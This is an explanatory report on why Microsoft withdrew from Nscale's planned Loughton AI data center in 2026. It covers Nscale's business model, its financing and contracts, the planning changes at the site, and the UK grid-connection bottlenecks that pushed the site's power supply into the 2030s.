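# Microsoft's withdrawal from Nscale's planned Loughton data center (October 2026)

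## The companies and the business of renting AI computing power

On 18 October 2026, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement to rent AI computing capacity at a data center that the British company Nscale plans in Loughton, Essex, northeast of London. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), and the authorities had told Nscale not to expect enough power there until the 2030s. Dina (2026) reported in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* that Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from its first public sale of shares as early as October, and that Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic together accounted for about 85% of its contracts.

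### What a neocloud sells and why Microsoft buys it

Nscale is a neocloud, a company that builds or leases data centers mainly to rent out AI chips. These chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed for computer graphics. They now do most AI computation because they can carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but they offer storage, databases and hundreds of other services as well.

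BTW Media lists Nscale's products as bare-metal and managed clusters, serverless inference and fine-tuning. A bare-metal cluster is a block of machines that the customer runs with its own software. In a managed cluster, Nscale does part of that work. With serverless inference, the customer sends requests to an AI model without dealing with the machines. Microsoft's agreements cover thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs on one site for several years.

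Microsoft builds its own data centers but also rents capacity from other companies. The research firm Sacra, in *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal*, attributes this to demand that Microsoft cannot meet quickly enough from its own buildings and to demand for capacity in particular regions. A European customer may want its data processed under European rules, or on clean power, and a neocloud with a suitable site may be able to offer that sooner. This is Sacra's interpretation, which Microsoft has not confirmed, but it fits Microsoft's behavior elsewhere. Microsoft supplied about 67% of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on Nscale's share-sale filing.

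Renting also shifts much of the risk from the tenant to the neocloud, which finds the site, borrows the money, buys the chips and waits for the electricity company. The tenant pays for working computers. If a site runs late, the tenant loses capacity it had counted on, which can be serious, but it does not own an unfinished building.

### From land to payment

A neocloud has to complete a series of steps before it earns anything from a new site, and a delay at one step usually holds up the later ones.

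Nscale first needs land, which it has obtained in several ways. It bought the Loughton site. In Texas it leases from Ionic Digital, and in Portugal it installs its chips at an existing data center campus. In Norway the industrial group Aker supplied land as part of an investment. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) put Aker's contribution at $285 million in cash and land, for 9.3% of Nscale.

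The site next needs a grid connection, meaning the right and the physical equipment to draw a stated amount of power from the public network from a stated date. Developers give the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). The number of megawatts limits the number of chips. Nscale planned about 104,000 GPUs for 240 MW in Texas and about 23,000 for 50 MW in Loughton. Both work out to a little over two kilowatts per chip, roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. The chip itself uses only part of this, and the equipment around it uses the rest. A developer can announce a campus based on a plan or a request for power, but it has a powered site only once the electricity is available in the amount the computers need.

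The developer can put up the building while waiting for the connection. The building is expensive, and lenders want to know who will pay for the capacity, so the developer looks early for an anchor tenant, a main customer whose contract helps to justify and finance the whole site. The anchor tenant therefore often signs before most of the physical work is done, which is how a young company can hold very large contracts but have few machines running. Microsoft would have been the anchor tenant at Loughton, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* noted.

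Chips need their own financing. The law firm Milbank (2026) announced in February that it had advised Nscale on a $1.4 billion "delayed draw term loan" backed by GPUs. The borrower takes such a loan in stages, as it needs the money, and the lender has a claim on the chips if the borrower fails to repay. Nscale was to spend the money on equipment for contracts it had already signed, with clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Chips make awkward collateral because Nvidia, which designs them, keeps releasing better ones. The 2025 agreements with Microsoft were for the GB300 generation. By the time Nscale prepared to list its shares, The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reported nearly 289,000 chips running or under contract, including 194,000 of the newer Vera Rubin type. If a site opens years late, its customer may no longer want the chips named in the original plan.

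Once the machines are installed and connected, the customer tests them. If the capacity works as agreed, the customer confirms this in a step called acceptance, and the paid term may start on that date. The customer then pays over a period of years. 金融界 pointed out that most of the money in Nscale's contracts depends on finished data centers, delivered chips and connected power. Until then, the company has to pay construction costs and interest but receives no rent from the site.

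### Nscale, its owners and its customers

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency-mining company from Melbourne. Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, started Arkon with Nathan Townsend, who later became a director of Nscale. A cryptocurrency mine is essentially a building full of specialized computers next to a supply of cheap electricity. The computers are of little use for AI, but the sites, the power supply and the experience of running them can be reused for it. Sacra describes IREN, one of Nscale's rivals, as making the same shift from Bitcoin mining to AI at a 50 MW site in Canada.

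The change of business took about a year. In December 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*, Payne announced that Arkon had secured $110 million, partly to expand mining in the United States and partly to start an AI cloud service from its data center in Norway. In February 2024 Arkon began trying to list in Amsterdam by merging with a shell company, but both sides had abandoned the plan by November. In between, Arkon spun out Nscale, which was incorporated on 29 May 2024, according to Britain's company register. Nscale's first major site was a former Arkon data center at Glomfjord in Norway that reportedly runs on hydroelectricity.

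Reporting on the September 2025 funding round, BTW Media wrote that public filings still named Arkon as Nscale's sole shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with the stakes outside investors were buying at the time. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, explains that in a May 2026 reorganization, a newly formed English company, Nscale Limited, became the parent of both the operating group and Arkon Energy. Nscale Limited is to become Nscale plc before the share sale closes.

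Nscale raised $155 million in December 2024 and $1.1 billion in September 2025. Aker led the September round, and Nscale named Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, Fidelity and the investment firm Point72 among the other participants. Nscale raised another $2 billion in March 2026, when it also took over the Norwegian projects it had been developing with Aker.

Nvidia both invests in Nscale and sells it chips. In 2025 it committed up to $500 million and expected to supply as many as 300,000 GPUs over time, according to BTW Media. In September 2026 Nscale agreed to more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which investors can later exchange for shares. Nvidia's part was $2 billion. In *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, Dina (2026) reported from an amended filing in November that Nscale's first public filing had disclosed only $1 billion of that. Nvidia will be the only holder of a class of non-voting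 shares.

Some of the money Nvidia invests in Nscale can come back to it as chip orders, so its investment is weaker evidence of Nscale's prospects than money from an investor with nothing to sell it. Dell, which works with Nscale on the Microsoft contracts, is in a similar position, but Fidelity and Point72 are not. Nvidia's shareholding also doesn't secure Nscale's supply of chips. Nscale warned investors that Nvidia has no duty to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products.

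Nscale depends on very few customers. Microsoft provided about 73% of its revenue in 2025, 金融界 reported, and a single customer that Nscale did not name provided 52% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the largest customer by contract value in August 2026, with agreements worth up to $44.6 billion for a campus in West Virginia. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has been a partner since 2025, when Nscale and Aker announced a Norwegian data center with OpenAI as an anchor customer.

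The business now in operation is much smaller. The Next Web put the number of chips running at about 25,000 and the company's data center capacity at 831 MW, with a target of 10 GW. At the power per chip planned for Texas, 25,000 chips would need less than 60 MW, so most of the 831 MW presumably isn't powering AI chips yet.

Nscale wants public investors to help close that gap through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. A company generally has to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. The standard form, the S-1, sets out the company's accounts, main contracts and risks. On 18 September 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, after submitting confidential drafts since February. It chose the New York Stock Exchange and left the price and number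 of shares to be filled in later. Most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from this filing and its amendments.

### The 2025 agreements with Microsoft

Microsoft and Nscale announced their first agreements in September and October 2025. The Texas deal of 15 October was their fourth in two months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). That day Nscale (2025) described the four deals as one package of about 200,000 GB300 GPUs; the figures for the individual sites add up to 191,600. The table shows the plans as of that date.

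| Site | GPUs | Power | Planned start of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, United States | about 104,000 | about 240 MW | third quarter of 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 | no figure in the announcement | no date in the announcement |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000 | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | first quarter of 2027 |
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 | no figure in the announcement | first quarter of 2026 |

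European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* valued Microsoft's contracts with Nscale at up to $14 billion for Texas and Portugal together and $6.2 billion for Norway. Both figures come to about $120,000 per GPU over the life of the contract. At the same rate, the Loughton contract would have been worth a little under $3 billion and the whole package about $23 billion. These totals are only estimates, since the terms may well have differed from country to country.

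In its announcement of the Texas agreement, Nscale originally said that Microsoft had an option on a second phase of 700 MW, starting in late 2027. On 5 November 2026 Nscale corrected the text, which now mentions only the potential to expand the campus to 700 MW. The same day, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Microsoft had turned down an optional 700 MW addition. Nscale did not specify what was wrong in the original sentence, but if Microsoft did have an option to turn down, the error may have been in the size or date of the second phase. Reuters' source said that Microsoft had made the decision months earlier, before Nscale filed its S-1, and that the existing Texas contract still stood, according to 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单，AI数据中心建设与算力需求面临重新定价* (2026).

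Microsoft kept signing agreements with Nscale after October 2025. Nscale's S-1 lists Microsoft agreements signed between September 2025 and April 2026, with terms running to 2033, and values them at about $43.8 billion. That is nearly twice the estimate for the original four sites. Loughton was a small part of the relationship from the start, with about 12% of the chips in the 2025 package.

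## The Loughton project from announcement to delay

In February 2023, fifteen months before Nscale was incorporated, Oladimeji (2023) reported in *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London* that Alandale Scaffolding had applied to Epping Forest District Council for permission to build a data center on the Loughton site, on Langston Road near Debden station. The three-story building was to have 185,150 square feet of space (about 17,200 square meters), with an electrical substation, offices and machinery on the roof. Alandale did not specify the power capacity or name a user, but it argued that the location's power, fiber and security made it suitable.

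The district council granted outline permission in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. Outline permission allows a certain kind of building on a site and leaves some details for later. The council settled the access, layout and scale, and left the appearance and landscaping open. A landowner can obtain outline permission without a tenant and then sell the land with it.

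In January 2025, Nscale announced that it had bought the Loughton site for its first UK data center. Digitalisation World's *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion* reported that Nscale described the site as equipped to support 50 MW of computing, with room to expand to 90 MW. The site did not yet have that electricity, and the supply was due only by the end of 2026, according to Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Computer Weekly gives the planned opening as late 2026.

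The local press mostly covered the jobs. BBC News' *Plans for £2bn AI centre and 750 jobs* quoted an Nscale executive who said a 50 MW data center would create a lot of construction work and also need people to run it. Ingham puts the permanent jobs at 250, so most of the 750 were presumably temporary.

Data Center Map's directory entry *Nscale Loughton* still lists an early specification of up to 45,000 GB200 GPUs, the generation before the GB300, going live in the fourth quarter of 2026. The first 50 MW can't support that many, because it would provide only 1.1 kilowatts (kW) for each GPU and its supporting equipment. With 90 MW, each GPU would have 2 kW, which is plausible, so the 45,000 probably described the site after its full expansion.

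### The supercomputer announced with Microsoft

Microsoft publicly joined the project on 16 September 2025, as part of a promise to spend $30 billion (£22 billion) in the UK between 2025 and 2028. Half of this was capital expenditure, which Microsoft said would enable it to build the country's largest supercomputer with Nscale, using more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs. The exact number was 23,040, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. BBC News' *What is the new AI supercomputer planned for Essex?* reported that work on the £2 billion data center was already under way and that it would open by 2026. In October, Nscale said the GPUs would serve Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, from the first quarter of 2027.

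In October 2025, Nscale claimed only that Loughton would have the UK's largest Nvidia AI supercomputer. Some later reports described the site itself as the largest, including *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) and Ingham, who wrote that it would be the UK's largest AI data center. A supercomputer of this kind is many chips wired together to work on a single job. A data center is the building and its power and cooling, and it can be far bigger than Loughton without containing such a supercomputer.

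Loughton would be far from the country's largest data center by power or floor space. The developer of a campus of about 300 MW near the M40 motorway told the government in its *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* that this size would place it among the ten largest data centers built or approved nationally. Loughton would have a sixth of that power at first and less than a third after expansion. Google's planned campus in the same district would also be larger, with up to 77,148 square meters of floor space under its planning record, *EPF/0849/25*. Alandale's original building had less than a quarter of that floor space, and Nscale's later enlargement still leaves it much smaller than Google's campus.

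### What 50 MW would run

Nvidia supplies the GB300 in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and the switches that connect them. The 23,040 GPUs would fill exactly 320 racks, so the order was almost certainly for full racks. Dividing 50 MW among them gives about 156 kW per rack, or 2.2 kW per GPU.

Equipment makers generally design for about 130 to 140 kW per GB300 rack, which covers the GPUs, the other processors, the memory, the switches inside the rack and the losses in its power supplies. 320 racks at full load would therefore draw between 42 and 45 MW. The remaining 5 to 8 MW would have to cover everything outside the racks, including the cooling pumps and chillers, the network between racks, data storage and the losses in the building's transformers. An efficient building with liquid cooling can run on that margin, but it would have little to spare.

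The margin also depends on whether the 50 MW covers the whole site or only the computers. In January 2025 Nscale described 50 MW of AI and high-performance computing capacity, which seems to mean power for the computers alone, excluding cooling. In October it called Loughton a 50 MW facility, which seems to mean the total for the site.

Nscale's Portuguese site for Microsoft seems to have somewhat more power per chip. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks large data centers partly through satellite images, lists 33 MW of power for computing equipment there and a first installation of 12,600 GB300s. That is 2.6 kW per GPU, and at the same rate Loughton's GPUs would need about 60 MW before cooling. The comparison is loose because the 33 MW may be what the Portuguese building can supply rather than what the chips draw. Still, the Loughton order would have used nearly all of the first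 50 MW, and each megawatt missing from the supply would have left about 460 GPUs idle.

### What the £2 billion covers

The £2 billion figure in most reports about Loughton seems to come from Nscale's January 2025 announcement that it would invest $2.5 billion, about £2 billion at the time, in the UK data center industry over three years. The money was for both modular data centers, which arrive as prefabricated units, and fixed ones like Loughton. By October 2026 Ingham was describing the £2 billion as a pledge to build and open the Loughton facility alone.

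Two other figures suggest what such a sum could buy. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed in July 2026 to charge large data center projects a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. Ingham reports Ofgem's estimate that this equals 2.5% to 7.5% of average project costs, which implies an average of about £9.5 million per megawatt, or £475 million for 50 MW. That presumably covers the building and its electrical and cooling equipment, but not AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Portuguese site has cost $1.3 billion so far, or about $103,000 per GPU. At the same cost per GPU, Loughton would cost $2.4 billion, or roughly £1.7 billion at the exchange rate used for Microsoft's UK pledge.

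Two billion pounds is therefore much more than the building alone would cost, and about what the building and 23,040 GPUs would cost together. If Nscale also meant the money to cover modular sites, it would have needed more.

The BBC reported that Microsoft had earmarked part of its $30 billion to fund the supercomputer. Nscale would have bought the machines and Microsoft would have rented them, so adding Microsoft's payments to Nscale's investment would count much of the same equipment twice.

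### A larger building and a later opening

Nscale wanted a bigger building than the one Alandale had designed. It applied under Section 73 of the Town and Country Planning Act, which lets a developer change the conditions of an existing permission without starting again. One condition at Loughton required the builder to follow a set of drawings, and Nscale asked to replace them.

The town council's planning committee considered the new design on 16 March 2026. According to Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 16 March 2026* (2026), the design had an 8% larger footprint, 50% more height, 55% more volume and 50% more capacity. The building would be more than one and a half times as high as a neighboring one at 1 Langston Road, and the plans no longer included some of the trees meant to screen it. The committee accepted that an earlier decision might have established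 that a data center could be built there, but it objected to the change and asked for a completely new application. It wanted independently verified evidence that the project would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, and reassurance about water, wildlife, noise and light. It also objected to two related applications, one on drainage and the other on the building's appearance and landscaping.

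Nscale had been quoting a power requirement of 50 MW since January 2025. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears* repeated that figure and said that the data center was 50% larger than originally proposed. The 50% is a comparison with Alandale's drawings, for which Oladimeji had found no power figure, so it does not measure a rise in Nscale's demand for power. Eastern Eye and Data Centre Review also wrongly attributed the objection to council officers, when it came from a committee of elected councillors. The town council could only advise, because the decision belonged to Epping Forest District Council.

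Data Centre Review noted in spring 2026 that the site was still in use as a scaffolding yard, more than a year after Nscale said it had bought it. This doesn't contradict the purchase, since a buyer may let the previous occupant stay until building starts. It is harder to reconcile with the BBC's September 2025 statement that work to build the data center was under way, unless that work consisted of design and paperwork.

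Nscale told The Telegraph in March that site investigation and permit work were under way and that it expected construction to begin in the second quarter of 2026. It expected the site to be operational in the second quarter of 2027, and said it had changed the schedule to install Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin 200 technology. This meant that Nscale no longer planned to install some or all of the 23,040 GB300s announced five months earlier. If each new chip needed more power, 50 MW would also support fewer of them.

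The new chips may well have contributed to the delay, but they can hardly have been the only reason. The site was still a scaffolding yard in spring 2026, so it had no realistic chance of opening by the end of that year, whichever chips it used. Even the revised schedule allowed only about twelve months from the start of construction to operation. According to Epoch AI, the first building at the Portuguese campus took nearly three years, from land clearing in early 2022 to completion in October 2024, and the Microsoft chips went into service there about a year and a half later. That developer may have been in less of a hurry, but twelve months still looks very optimistic by comparison.

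A member of Parliament asked the government in March whether anyone had signed a formal contract with Nscale for the construction. The junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in a written answer of 30 March that delivery and commercial plans were for the lead private investor to confirm (Narayan, 2026, *Nscale*).

### The permission and what followed

The district council approved the larger building despite the objections. Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 20 July 2026* (2026) describe both the outline permission and the Section 73 change as approved. Thirty-four members of the public attended that meeting, some of them because of the data center. The town council's committee noted a petition with more than 2,000 signatures and local MP Neil Hudson's support for the campaign. It advised residents to send their objections to the district council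 because it could not reverse the decision itself.

Two new applications were on the agenda that evening, one on archaeology and one on designing the building to deter crime. *1, Langston Road, Loughton, IG10 3SD*, a page about a neighboring property on the planning tracker Plota, also lists an application about contaminated land at the data center site. Developers usually have to settle archaeology and contamination before they dig, so these filings are a sign of preparation for construction. They also suggest that full construction had not begun by 20 July, three weeks after the end of the quarter in which Nscale had expected to start.

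In the same month, BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign* reported that construction had been delayed until 2027 because the project was being redesigned for more powerful computing systems. If this meant that building work would not start until 2027, an opening in the second quarter of that year was already impossible. BTW Media also expected the national government, which had reportedly written to the council in support of the project, to approve it, but the approvals in the July minutes came from the district council.

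Nscale had planning permission for Loughton, but on 3 October 2026 *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the site could not get enough power from the grid. The Telegraph reported Microsoft's exit two weeks later. The table shows how the schedule changed.

| Date of statement | Schedule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | in service by late 2026 | Computer Weekly, from Nscale |
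| October 2025 | GPUs in service from the first quarter of 2027 | Nscale |
| March 2026 | construction from the second quarter of 2026, operation in the second quarter of 2027 | Eastern Eye, from Nscale |
| July 2026 | construction delayed until 2027 | BTW Media |
| October 2026 | no opening date, grid connection in the 2030s | Ingham |

The first change may not have been a delay, because a building that opened in late 2026 could have had its chips in service a few months later. The move to the second quarter of 2027 added about three months. By the stated schedule, Nscale was running a few months late until the autumn of 2026, when the delay grew to several years.

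The Loughton site now has permission for a data center but no publicly announced customer or opening date. Nscale says it remains committed to the project and is exploring alternative power sources for it, as well as other UK sites for expansion. It has not said what those power sources might be or when they could start.

Nscale's permission could also lapse before the grid is ready. In England an outline permission normally lapses unless work begins within two years of the council approving the last reserved details, which at Loughton are the appearance and landscaping. If the council approves those on an ordinary timetable, the deadline will fall well before the 2030s. A limited start, such as digging part of the foundations, is generally enough to prevent this, so Nscale could keep its right to build at fairly low cost while it looks for electricity and a new tenant.

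## Why the Loughton site may wait until the 2030s for electricity

Electricity would reach the Loughton site through two networks. The transmission network carries power across the country at up to 400,000 volts (400 kV), mostly on pylons. At large substations, transformers lower the voltage, and a regional distribution network then delivers the power to homes and businesses. National Grid owns the transmission network in England and Wales. UK Power Networks owns the distribution network in London and the east and southeast of England, including Loughton.

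The data center would be a very large customer for a distribution network. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) calculated that 90 MW, used continuously, would match the electricity use of about 315,000 typical British homes. On the same basis, the first 50 MW would match the use of about 175,000 homes, roughly three times the number in Epping Forest district.

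### How a large user gets a connection

A developer first applies to the distribution company, in this case UK Power Networks, and states how much power it wants, where and from when. The company's engineers check whether the local cables and substations can carry the extra load, and they normally have three months to make an offer. For 50 MW or more, a developer usually needs its own high-voltage cables and a substation on the site.

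UK Power Networks also has to check whether the transmission substation that feeds the area can safely supply the new load. If it cannot, UK Power Networks applies to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs Britain's electricity system and manages access to the transmission network. NESO and National Grid then work out what National Grid would have to build.

The safe limit is well below what the equipment can normally carry, because the network has to keep supplying its customers when something breaks. Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 240 MW. Together they can supply 720 MW, but only 480 MW if one fails, so engineers plan for about 480 MW. If existing customers need 350 MW at the busiest hour and other developers hold contracts for 100 MW, only 30 MW is left. A 50 MW data center would have to wait for a fourth transformer, even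 though the substation would usually have plenty of spare capacity.

The developer next receives an offer with a connection date, a price and a list of the work that must be done first. If it accepts, it gets a contract and a place in the queue, but the date can still change because it usually depends on work by National Grid and UK Power Networks. Other customers are also waiting for some of that work. Since 2023 the developer has paid mainly for the equipment that serves its own site, while electricity customers in general pay most of the cost of strengthening the shared distribution network.

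These reinforcement works usually take the longest. UK Power Networks can often lay a new cable within two or three years, but National Grid may need land, planning consent and transformers that it has to order years ahead. It can also switch off existing lines only when the rest of the network can carry their load. At Uxbridge Moor, on the western edge of London, it is building a 400 kV substation because data centers there have requested about 1.8 GW. National Grid's *Uxbridge Moor substation site* describes this as the largest new substation on its network. The company plans to spend £35 billion between 2026 and 2031 on connecting large users and new power stations.

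The last step is energization, when engineers test the equipment and switch on the supply. The data center buys its electricity from a supplier under a separate contract, and its load rises as it installs its chips. Ofgem, the regulator, approves the connection rules and decides how much the network companies may spend, but it doesn't normally set the date for an individual site.

### How the date moved to the 2030s

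When Nscale bought the site in January 2025, it expected power by the end of 2026. The first public sign of trouble with the grid connection came on 13 July 2026, when The Telegraph reported that it would not be ready for the planned 2027 opening. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* repeated this and added that Nscale still expected to get 90 MW eventually.

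Accounts from that month differ on whether Nscale had a connection. Pratty's *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported that the site was still waiting for one. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that Nscale had won a 90 MW connection and then learned that the power would arrive too late. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can hold a contract for a connection years before anyone builds it.

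The July reports said only that 2027 was too early. By 29 September, Euronews was reporting that the site might have to wait until the 2030s. A few days later InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechRadar, attributed that date to UK Power Networks, which had told Nscale that the network could not supply the power it needed before the early 2030s. Ingham credits The Telegraph with reporting this first, on 18 October, but the news had been public for almost three weeks by then.

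The Next Web attributed the July notice to National Grid, and Dina later wrote only of "authorities". UK Power Networks is more likely to have sent it, since a distribution customer deals with the distribution company. It may well have been passing on a date that depended on National Grid's works.

None of the companies has explained in detail why the connection date moved from the end of 2026 to 2030 or later, a delay of at least three years. The original date may have depended on National Grid finishing certain works sooner, or UK Power Networks may have given it before anyone had fully assessed the transmission network. Nscale may also have raised its request from the initial 50 MW, since most reports of the delay refer to a 90 MW connection, and a substation with enough capacity for the smaller request may not have enough for the larger one.

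Nscale might get some power earlier if the 2030s date applies only to the full 90 MW. According to Euronews' headline, the site may have to wait for "enough" power, which leaves that possibility open. But Ingham wrote that the site would not be connected until the 2030s. The difference matters because the chips planned for Microsoft needed only the first 50 MW.

### What "London-wide" means

Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" in the statement quoted in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026), but did not say which substation or line was short of capacity.

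The bottleneck is most likely in the transmission network. A shortage on the cables around Langston Road would affect Loughton rather than London, and UK Power Networks could probably fix it before the 2030s. A wait this long is more likely to be for a new transmission substation, new transformers or a stronger line. National Grid also told The Guardian, according to InternetUA, that it was working with NESO, the distribution companies and its customers to speed up connections where possible.

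A shortage of power stations is a less likely explanation. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, distinguishes between connecting a data center to the grid and connecting enough new generation to supply it, and Loughton's problem seems to be the first. Even if Britain had surplus electricity on a windy night, a substation that was already full could not deliver another 50 MW.

Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* puts 1.7 GW of the UK's 2.4 GW of data centers within 20 miles of London, and Loughton is about 12 miles from the center. NESO told Parliament in written evidence that data centers have traditionally been built near large populations because many of their users, such as financial firms and gaming companies, need fast responses. Much AI work, especially training models, can tolerate longer delays. Microsoft's other agreements with Nscale cover sites in northern Norway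 and on the Portuguese coast, so at least some of its AI computing evidently doesn't have to be near London.

The Greater London Authority also reports a shortage of transmission capacity and says new data center connections take 7 to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 years in other European markets. Seven years from Nscale's purchase of the site would be early 2032, which fits the date Nscale received. But the authority says the limits have emerged "particularly in West London", and Loughton is on the opposite side of the city. The Uxbridge Moor substation, about 40 km away, is therefore unlikely to free much capacity for Loughton.

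"London-wide" may still be accurate. The high-voltage lines around the capital feed many substations, and a weak section can delay connections for customers in several areas. The phrase was also convenient for Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares and told investors and customers in the same sentence that its other contracts were unaffected. It is hard to judge how much of London is affected until National Grid or UK Power Networks identifies the works that Loughton is waiting for.

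### The connection queue

Developers have asked for far more power than Britain uses. The table gives the main published totals.

| Date | What the total covers | Power | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | contracted offers to electricity users of all kinds | 41 GW | Ingham, from Ofgem |
| June 2025 | the same | 125 GW, of which data centers at least 80 GW | Ingham, from Ofgem |
| June 2026 | 315 data centers waiting for a connection | 73 GW | InternetUA, from Ofgem |

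Contracted demand grew by 84 GW in the seven months to June 2025. That is 12 GW a month, or five times the capacity of all the UK's existing data centers. InternetUA compares the 73 GW with a national capacity of 45 GW, but 45 GW is roughly the country's peak demand, and its power stations, wind farms and solar farms can produce much more when they all run. The Daily Tribune's *UK data centre boom pushes operators toward gas power amid grid delays* put the data centers in the queue at around 100 GW, also in June 2026. The two totals probably cover different things, such as signed contracts in one case and all requests in the other, so the fall from 80 GW to 73 GW doesn't necessarily mean that developers have started to leave.

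Many of these projects will never be built. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explains that some investors seek an early connection date hoping to sell the site to a data center operator. A developer can also apply for connections at several sites and build only where it gets the best date. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*, a law firm's guide to the reforms, says that holding a place in the queue used to be cheap, while a company that intends to build can wait seven or eight years.

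A speculative contract delays other customers because engineers have to plan as if the developer will use it. Even if the 100 MW of contracts in the three-transformer example belonged to projects that nobody will build, the substation would still have only 30 MW left to offer, and National Grid would have to plan a fourth transformer for the next customer. NESO told Parliament that growth projections for data centers were "highly uncertain" and that the sector involved significant speculation. Not knowing which projects are real also makes it difficult for NESO to decide where National Grid should build first.

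NESO and Ofgem have tried to fix this in stages. In 2025 they replaced a queue ordered largely by application date with one that the Greater London Authority summarizes as "first ready and needed, first connected". To keep its place, a project had to show that it was ready, for example by having rights to the land. Whether it was needed depended mainly on the government's plan for clean power in 2030. That plan set amounts for wind, solar and batteries but no comparable limit for data centers, so the reform removed many surplus generation projects from the queue but had less effect on projects that would draw power from the grid.

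On 29 July 2026, Ofgem announced a proposed fee per megawatt that developers of large data centers would pay when they accept a connection offer. They would get the money back when the site receives power and lose it if the project leaves the queue early. For 90 MW, the fee would be between £21 million and £64 million. A company planning to build a £2 billion project could afford that, but an investor holding options on land at ten sites probably could not.

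According to Slaughter and May's *Ofgem's plan to cull the data centre connection queue*, developers would have to declare whether their project is a data center, and could lose the connection if they declared falsely. A mixed development would pay the fee only for its data center part. The fee would be added to the existing securities, which are guarantees customers give in case they withdraw after the network companies have started work. Ofgem was considering a separate rule change, CMP417, that would reduce those securities for electricity users. Slaughter and May considered its approval likely, in which case part of the fee's deterrent effect would only replace what was lost by reducing the securities.

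### Whether the reforms could help Loughton

Loughton looks better prepared than many projects in the queue. Nscale owns the land and has planning permission, and the 90 MW site is less than half the size of the average project in Ofgem's June count. But the site lost its only publicly announced customer in October 2026, which weakens any argument that it needs power urgently.

A project's place in the national total is also a poor guide to its connection date. If a speculative project in Scotland gives up its contract, Loughton doesn't benefit, because the two wouldn't have used the same substations and lines. Even if a departing project would have shared them, the freed capacity might go first to a project that has waited longer, or National Grid might still need to replace the same equipment.

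The 2025 reform dealt mainly with power generation and with customers connected directly to the transmission network. Loughton is a customer of UK Power Networks and falls into neither group, so the reform may have had little direct effect on it. The site is also outside the AI growth zones, for which the government has promised faster connections. Ofgem's proposed fee could help more, but the consultation closed only on 16 September 2026, and developers would need time to pay or withdraw before NESO and the network companies could recalculate connection dates.

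BCLP's *The energy nexus*, another law firm's analysis, questioned whether the reforms would free enough capacity and give developers enough certainty about costs and dates. That doubt seems justified at Loughton. A shorter queue might bring the connection forward by a year or more if the delay comes mostly from contracts that nobody will use, but the reforms could save very little time if National Grid has to build a substation anyway.

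### A smaller or interruptible connection

In July, Data Centre Review said Nscale could either delay the project or find temporary power until the connection is ready. Nscale has not published a design for an alternative supply, so the needs and timetables below are estimates for a 50 MW site.

A smaller connection would be the simplest option. With 10 MW, Nscale could run about 4,600 of the GB300 chips originally planned and add the rest later. Nscale would need a revised agreement with UK Power Networks but probably no new planning permission beyond what the building already requires. If the local substation has room, the connection could realistically be ready in one to two years, about as long as it would take to build the data center. Such a site would be much less useful to a tenant that wants more than 20,000 chips working together, and the cost of the building and its high-voltage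 equipment would be spread over far fewer chips.

Nscale could also ask for 50 MW and agree to reduce its load when the network is under strain. Networks are usually short of capacity for only part of the year, typically on cold winter evenings or when equipment is out of service. British distribution companies already offer some customers such flexible connections. Because the problem at Loughton seems to be on the transmission network, NESO would also have to accept the arrangement.

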